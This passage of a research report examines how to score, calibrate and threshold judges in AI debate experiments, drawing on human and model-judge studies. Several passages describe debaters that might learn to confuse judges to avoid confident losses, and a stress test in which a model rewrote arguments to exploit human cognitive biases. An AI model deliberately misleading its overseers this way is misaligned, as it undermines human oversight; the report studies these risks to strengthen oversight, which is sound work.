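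The study also reports a "truth-aligned confidence shift", which appears to count confidence as positive when the judge is right and negative when the judge is wrong. Debate raised it by about 15 points in both groups. Consultancy raised it by 6.9 points among sceptical judges and lowered it by 12.6 among mainstream ones. Because the score is linear, judges can raise it by overstating their confidence. A judge who is right 80% of the time and goes from 80% to 99% confidence would improve this score but worsen their log score by an average of 0.62 bits.

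### Choosing a score

Accuracy is enough for someone who will use only the judge's verdicts. Log loss and the Brier score matter when people treat confident and unsure verdicts differently, and the choice between the two scores depends on how much confidence people require before acting. One overseer might approve an answer at 60%, and another might insist on 99%. The Brier score weights every possible threshold equally, whereas log loss gives far more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%. Log loss is therefore better when an overseer acts only on near-certainty and a single confident mistake is very harmful.

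For a small experiment with human judges, the Brier score is safer because a single accidental answer affects it less. Khan and colleagues read the judges' explanations for every wrong verdict and found that about 4% of the wrong verdicts in debates were accidents, in which the judge had meant to choose the other answer. In a set of 100 judgments, one such accident at 99% confidence adds about 0.07 bits to the average log loss, which is more than the penalty Michael and colleagues applied for an extra round, but only 0.01 to the Brier score.

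Neither score measures calibration alone, although both Khan and colleagues and the COVID-19 researchers use lower Brier scores as evidence of better calibration. A judge who is right 95% of the time but gives only 80% confidence is badly calibrated, yet has a Brier score of 0.07, much lower than the 0.25 of a perfectly calibrated judge who knows nothing and gives 50%. Researchers can split the Brier score into a part for calibration and a part for how well the judge separates likely answers from unlikely ones.

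A scoring rule designed for judges can also be a poor reward for debaters. With log scores, two debaters receive −1 each if the judge stays at 50%, for a total of −2. If the judge moves to 90% on one answer, they receive −0.15 and −3.32, for a total of −3.47. Two debaters who don't know which of them will win would therefore both do better on average by leaving the judge undecided, and AI systems in training might learn to do that by being confusing. Rewarding each debater with the judge's probability on its answer removes this shared interest, because the two rewards always add up to 1. This reward would be improper for a judge, but that doesn't matter here because debaters aren't reporting their beliefs.

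Researchers can also correct a judge's stated probabilities before scoring them. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) had panels of automatic judges pick the better of two responses, and compared keeping only the most accurate judges with keeping them all. Without correction, dropping weak judges could improve accuracy. But when Li used a sample of labelled cases to correct the combined probabilities, the full panel usually had the lower log loss. A judge that is reliably wrong 70% of the time is as useful after correction as one that is right 70% of the time, because the correction reverses its votes.

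On a benchmark with 174 judges, log loss was 0.006 with the full panel and 0.013 with the best five judges. Li used natural logarithms, so always saying 50% gives a log loss of 0.693 instead of the 1 it gives in base 2, and limited probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Each test set had about 930 pairs, so one mistake at the limit adds about 0.007 to the average, which is about the whole difference between the panels.

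The same kind of correction would help the judge who is right 80% of the time and always says 99%. Replacing each 99% with 80% raises the average log score from −1.34 to −0.72 without changing any verdicts. Corrected scores are useful for estimating how much an overseer could learn from a debate, while uncorrected scores show what would happen if people relied on the judge's stated confidence. But the correction has to be learned on questions with known answers, and it may not hold for the harder questions that debate is meant for.

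## Calibration curves, calibration error and acting only on confident judgments

Log loss and the Brier score each summarize a judge's performance in one number, which doesn't show the confidence levels at which the judge is miscalibrated. A judge may be well calibrated at 60% confidence but far too confident at 95%. A calibration curve shows this by comparing stated confidence with accuracy at each level.

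### A curve from twenty judgments

Suppose a judge has decided twenty debates. For each one, we record whether the judge chose the right answer and how confident the judge was in that choice. When there are two possible answers, this confidence lies between 50% and 100%. We then sort the judgments by confidence into bins ten percentage points wide, and calculate the average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin.

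| Bin | Stated confidences (%) | Average | Right | Share right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 52, 54, 56, 58 | 55% | 2 of 4 | 50% | 5 |
| 60–70% | 62, 64, 66, 68 | 65% | 3 of 4 | 75% | 10 |
| 70–80% | 74, 76 | 75% | 2 of 2 | 100% | 25 |
| 80–90% | 84, 86 | 85% | 1 of 2 | 50% | 35 |
| 90–100% | 91, 93, 95, 95, 95, 95, 97, 99 | 95% | 6 of 8 | 75% | 20 |

The calibration curve plots the share of correct judgments against the average confidence, with one point per bin. A perfectly calibrated judge's points all lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean overconfidence and points above it mean underconfidence. This judge is therefore underconfident between 60% and 80% and overconfident elsewhere.

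*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of judgments in it:

ECE = Σ (judgments in bin / all judgments) × |share right − average confidence|

For the twenty judgments, the ECE is (4×5 + 4×10 + 2×25 + 2×35 + 8×20)/20 = 340/20 = 17 points, usually written 0.17. The judge's average confidence is 78% and accuracy is 70%, a difference of 8 points. The ECE is larger because underconfidence in one bin doesn't cancel overconfidence in another.

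### Perfectly calibrated and useless

A low calibration error doesn't mean that a judge is any good. To see why, we can split the Brier score into three parts. Let p be the probability the judge gives to the first of the two answers listed, and group together all sessions with the same p. In group k, which has nₖ of the N sessions, the judge states pₖ and the first answer is correct in a share oₖ of sessions. Across all sessions, that share is ō. Then

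Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first term, *reliability*, is a squared version of calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. The second, *resolution*, measures how well the judge separates sessions where the first answer is likely to be correct from those where it isn't. Higher resolution is better, so it is subtracted. The last term, *uncertainty*, depends only on the questions and equals 0.25 when each position holds the correct answer half the time. The split is exact if all the stated probabilities in a bin are the same, and approximate otherwise.

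Here are four judges on balanced questions. Each has the same accuracy whichever answer is correct.

| Judge | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Right 80% of the time, says 80% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Right 80% of the time, says 99% | 0.036 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.196 |
| Right 95% of the time, says 80% | 0.023 | 0.203 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

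The first judge is perfectly calibrated, because the first answer is correct in exactly half of the sessions where the judge says 50%. But the judge's resolution is zero, so the verdicts don't help anyone tell which answer is correct. A ranking by calibration error alone would still place this judge above the one who is right 95% of the time.

The two judges who are right 80% of the time differ only in reliability, so correcting the overconfident judge's probabilities removes the difference. Relabelling the first judge's answers can't create resolution, because that judge gave the same answer in every session.

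### Calibration in the first human debates

Michael and colleagues calculated ECE for their judges' final verdicts, using bins ten points wide. The last column below is this report's own calculation of the average ECE that a perfectly calibrated judge would show by chance if the verdicts were spread evenly over five bins.

| Setting | Sessions | ECE | ECE expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
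| Human debate | 154 | 0.11 | about 0.06 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 0.16 | about 0.08 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 0.17 | about 0.07 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 0.17 | about 0.08 |

Judges were best calibrated in human debate, but in all four settings they were overconfident when they were more than 90% sure. When human-debate judges were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time, whereas well-calibrated judges would be right at least 95% of the time. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in human debate and overconfident in human consultancy.

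Errors made with high confidence matter most for supervision. Michael and colleagues expect some debates to be too complicated for any judge to follow, and hope the judge will then stay unsure instead of becoming confidently wrong. Their judges' record at above 90% confidence doesn't yet support relying on that hope.

They also drew calibration curves from the probabilities judges gave at every turn, because the final verdicts alone left some bins nearly empty. With every turn included, GPT-4 debate had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). They say this is probably because many of the judges' answers in GPT-4 debate lay between 50% and 60%, where judges were better calibrated than elsewhere. For example, if a judge gives 60 answers at 50%, half of them right, and 40 answers at 95%, three quarters of them right, the ECE is only 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, even though the judge is 20 points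 overconfident on the 95% answers. Using every turn also means that a judge who sticks to a wrong answer at 90% for four turns adds four errors to the curve.

### How bins and small samples distort the figure

The ECE of the twenty judgments depends on how we group them. It is 8 points with a single bin, 15 with two bins split at 80%, and 17 with the original five. With a separate bin for every judgment it is about 37, because the accuracy in each bin is then either 0% or 100%, which is far from a confidence like 65%. Wide bins can make the ECE too low because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within them, and narrow bins can make it too high because they contain so few judgments that chance has a large effect.

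Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, warn that expected calibration error (ECE) with fixed bins can be substantially biased, citing Roelofs and colleagues (2022). They use the Brier score and log loss as their main measures instead, partly so that a judge can't score well by always giving the same uninformative answer.

The bias is large in experiments of about 100 sessions. If a perfectly calibrated judge spreads 100 verdicts evenly over five bins, each bin has only 20. In the 70–80% bin, the share of correct verdicts will typically differ from 75% by about 8 points by chance. Averaging these gaps over all five bins gives an expected ECE of about 0.07 instead of zero. It would be lower if the judge's confidence were close to 100% in most verdicts, because chance variation is smaller there.

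This also affects the comparison between settings. Human debate had more sessions than any other setting, so its ECE has less upward bias. If verdicts were evenly spread, this difference in bias could account for up to about 0.02 of its lead of 0.05 to 0.06. The rest may well be real, but Michael and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures. A paper that reports ECE should at least give the number of judgments in each bin.

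### Keeping only the confident verdicts

An overseer can accept only the verdicts at or above a confidence threshold and send the rest for more checking. *Coverage* is the share of verdicts accepted, and *selective accuracy* is the share of accepted verdicts that are right.

Khan and colleagues tested the use of a confidence threshold with human judges who read finished debates without asking questions. When they dropped every verdict below 75% confidence, 65% of the verdicts remained, and 94% of those were right. Accuracy without a threshold was 88%, so 100 verdicts would include about 12 errors, with about 4 among the 65 kept and 8 among the 35 dropped. At every threshold they tried, accuracy on the remaining verdicts was higher with debate than with consultancy.

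The judges were also underconfident by these figures, as Khan and colleagues found from their calibration curves. The dropped verdicts had stated confidences of 55% to 70%, yet about 77% of them must have been right for overall accuracy to reach 88%. The form's 95% limit can make very sure judges look underconfident, but it can't explain this result, because the judges could have chosen a higher number for these verdicts.

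Judges who were more than 90% confident were overconfident in the early study by Michael and colleagues, but not in the one by Khan and colleagues. One difference is that Michael and colleagues let judges stop whenever they liked. In a third of the wrong human-debate verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, before the debaters could answer the judge's latest reasoning. Khan and colleagues fixed the length at three rounds. They also selected 21 of 30 judges based on how often the judges agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions.

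Selective accuracy depends only on how confidence ranks the verdicts. If a judge doubled the distance of every confidence from 50%, turning 60% into 70% and 70% into 90%, calibration would change, but the most confident half of the verdicts would stay the same. A badly calibrated judge can therefore be very useful for selection. If a judge gives every verdict 88% confidence, those confidences can't be used to select among the verdicts, even if the judge is perfectly calibrated.

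### Confident judges who were usually wrong

In October 2026, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues reported a case where confidence did not help, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. In their study, 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, a language model had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, by making them longer, adding professional jargon, using logical fallacies, or repeatedly returning to facts stated at the start. The researchers applied each technique to the true side and the false side equally often, and judges shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it (p = 0.002).

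Judges rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The 107 who chose 6 or 7 were right less than half the time, but accuracy across all 369 judges was only about 52%, and the margin of error for a group of 107 is about nine points. High confidence was therefore uninformative in this experiment, but there is no good evidence that confident judges tended to be wrong.

Carro and colleagues found the opposite in their 2026 study of claims about science and technology. Among people who had read a debate about the claim they were judging, accuracy was 61.3% across all verdicts and 74.0% across those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0%, and only 27.6% of the verdicts met it. The rest were correct about 56% of the time. The most confident group probably had between 60 and 90 people, so its accuracy is uncertain by about ten percentage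 points either way, but it is still well above that of the rest.

Carro and colleagues also compared people by how confident they were before the debate. Those who began with low confidence gained about four points more accuracy than those who began with high confidence, but this difference could be due to chance. Weighting votes by confidence, instead of discarding the unsure ones, helped a little. Groups that voted after reading a debate were right 62.5% of the time with equal votes and 65.3% when confident members' votes counted for more. The percentages fit 72 groups, so weighting added two correct decisions.

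### What differs between the two designs

The rating scales probably don't explain the disagreement. Neither study asked for probabilities, and acting only on confident verdicts works as long as more confident verdicts are right more often. Inexperience doesn't explain it either, because in both studies each person judged only one debate.

The choice of questions is a more likely explanation. Liu and colleagues used only four stories. Among the 242 people whose written explanations they analysed, accuracy ranged from 72% on the easiest story to 29% on the hardest, far below chance. Something in the debates about the hardest story led most people to the wrong suspect. If people feel surest when the arguments seem to point clearly one way, their confident judgments will tend to be right on an easy story and wrong on a misleading one. With only four stories, these effects can easily cancel out.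 Carro and colleagues used 100 claims, so one misleading claim would matter much less.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which Liu and colleagues attribute to speaking order. But the true side spoke first in every debate about the two easier stories and second in every debate about the two harder ones, so the difference could come from the stories themselves.

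The rewritten arguments may also have weakened the link between confidence and truth. The odds that a judge had sided with the rewritten argument rose by 19% with each extra point of confidence, though this was barely significant (p = 0.048). The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the rewritten side and moved none away from it. The experiment is therefore a stress test and doesn't show how often debaters would use such techniques without being told to, but a debater trained to win would have a reason to find them.

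People's reasons seemed to be a better guide to their accuracy than their confidence was, but mainly because of one story about a stolen necklace. Across all the stories, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for everyone else. On the necklace story, the figures were 85% and 25%. On the easiest story, people who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others.

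An overseer therefore can't take a threshold from one experiment and use it in another. A threshold of 75 gave 94% accuracy in Khan and colleagues' debates but 74% in Carro and colleagues'. To choose a threshold, the overseer needs a sample of similar questions with known answers, which should include some that tend to mislead people.

### Getting a usable probability from a model

An experimenter can measure a model judge's confidence by asking it to state a probability or, as Khan and colleagues did with GPT-4-Turbo, by reading its *token probabilities*, the chances it gives to each possible next word. They found GPT-4-Turbo overconfident in every protocol, unlike their human judges. In consultancy, even its most confident verdicts were not highly accurate.

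*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared both methods on 490 pairs of chatbot answers. When the token probability for answer A was above 80%, it averaged 98%, but A was better only 61% of the time. When the judge stated a probability above 80%, the average was 88% and A was better 76% of the time. Across five bins, the average error was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones. These averages weight every bin equally, whereas ECE weights each bin by its number of pairs. Using ECE's weighting would probably raise the average error for token probabilities, because most of them were above 80% or below 20%, where the errors were 0.37 and 0.29.

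Landesberg suggests that a model asked for just "A" or "B" has already committed to an answer, while asking for a number makes it account for its uncertainty. That may be true of this judge, but stated probabilities aren't always better. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's were overconfident too.

### Corrections that don't travel

If a judge is consistently overconfident, a formula can correct its probabilities. *Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds of each probability by a constant T, chosen using questions with known answers. With T = 3.3, a stated 99% becomes 80%, 90% becomes 66%, and 50% stays the same. *Platt scaling* also adds a constant to the log-odds, which can move every probability up or down.

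Afrin and Shihab tested whether a calibration correction learned on one kind of task works on another. Their judges gave the probability that a single answer was correct, in eight areas including mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. In the main experiment, which used eight small open models as judges, Platt scaling learned in one area made the Brier score worse in 34% of transfers to another area. Temperature scaling made it worse in 13% of transfers and improved it by 0.147 on average. Learning the temperature from 16 labelled answers in the new area worked better, improving the score by 0.171 on average and making it worse in 9% of cases.

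Platt scaling probably transfers poorly to new areas because its added constant reflects how often answers were correct in the original area. If most of the mathematics answers were wrong, the fitted formula lowers every probability, which is a mistake in an area where most answers are right. A debate judge should avoid this problem, because swapping the two answers ought to turn a probability of 70% into 30%. That requires an added constant of zero, which reduces Platt scaling to temperature scaling. The more encouraging result, for temperature scaling, is therefore the relevant one for debate, though the experiment included no debates.

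Stronger judges gained less from corrections learned in another area. With four newer models of seven to nine billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted in another area did harm in 55% of transfers. It also made Claude Sonnet 4.5 worse on average, while Platt scaling fitted to 16 labels from the new area improved that judge and did no harm in any transfer. Each test had only 24 answers, so these results are noisy.

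Correcting a judge's calibration in a new area requires some labels from that area. Suppose the judge says 50% for every answer there, and either 25% or 75% of those answers are correct. Without labels, the two cases look identical, so any correction must give the same number in both, and that number will be at least 25 percentage points off in one of them. This is a problem for debate, which people want to use on questions that nobody can label.

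The threshold also needs to be chosen again after every correction, because a correction can change how many verdicts pass it. Temperature scaling keeps verdicts in the same order of confidence, but if it moves the confidences towards 50%, fewer verdicts will pass a cutoff of 75%. When Afrin and Shihab applied Platt scaling with a fixed cutoff of 50%, the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the decisions were worse by their measure.

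### Why train a calibrated judge?

Arnesen and colleagues needed the judge's probabilities to be good because they used them as the reward for training their debater. If a judge gives 99% to whichever side is ahead, a speech that makes a strong case slightly stronger earns almost no extra reward, and the debater has little to learn from. The judge must also be unsure when the evidence is weak, but ordinary GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants too readily.

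Training the judge on human verdicts made it more accurate and better calibrated in both formats on transcripts held back from training. The researchers had trained it to state its confidence, but its token probabilities for the two debaters' names were better calibrated than its stated confidence. Those probabilities had clustered near 0% and 100% before this training but no longer did afterwards.

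The researchers also tried rewarding debaters with the logarithm or the log-odds of the judge's confidence. These debaters won 41% and 42% of their debates, respectively, against one rewarded with the confidence itself, so the researchers kept that reward.

The new judge had learned from consultancies by people and GPT-4 models. It did not stay balanced when it moved to the much smaller Llama consultant, and was at first too sceptical. Arnesen and colleagues suspect that the Llama model's arguments were weaker or unfamiliar. Training a debater is meant to change its arguments, so a judge calibrated before training needs to be checked again on the new arguments.
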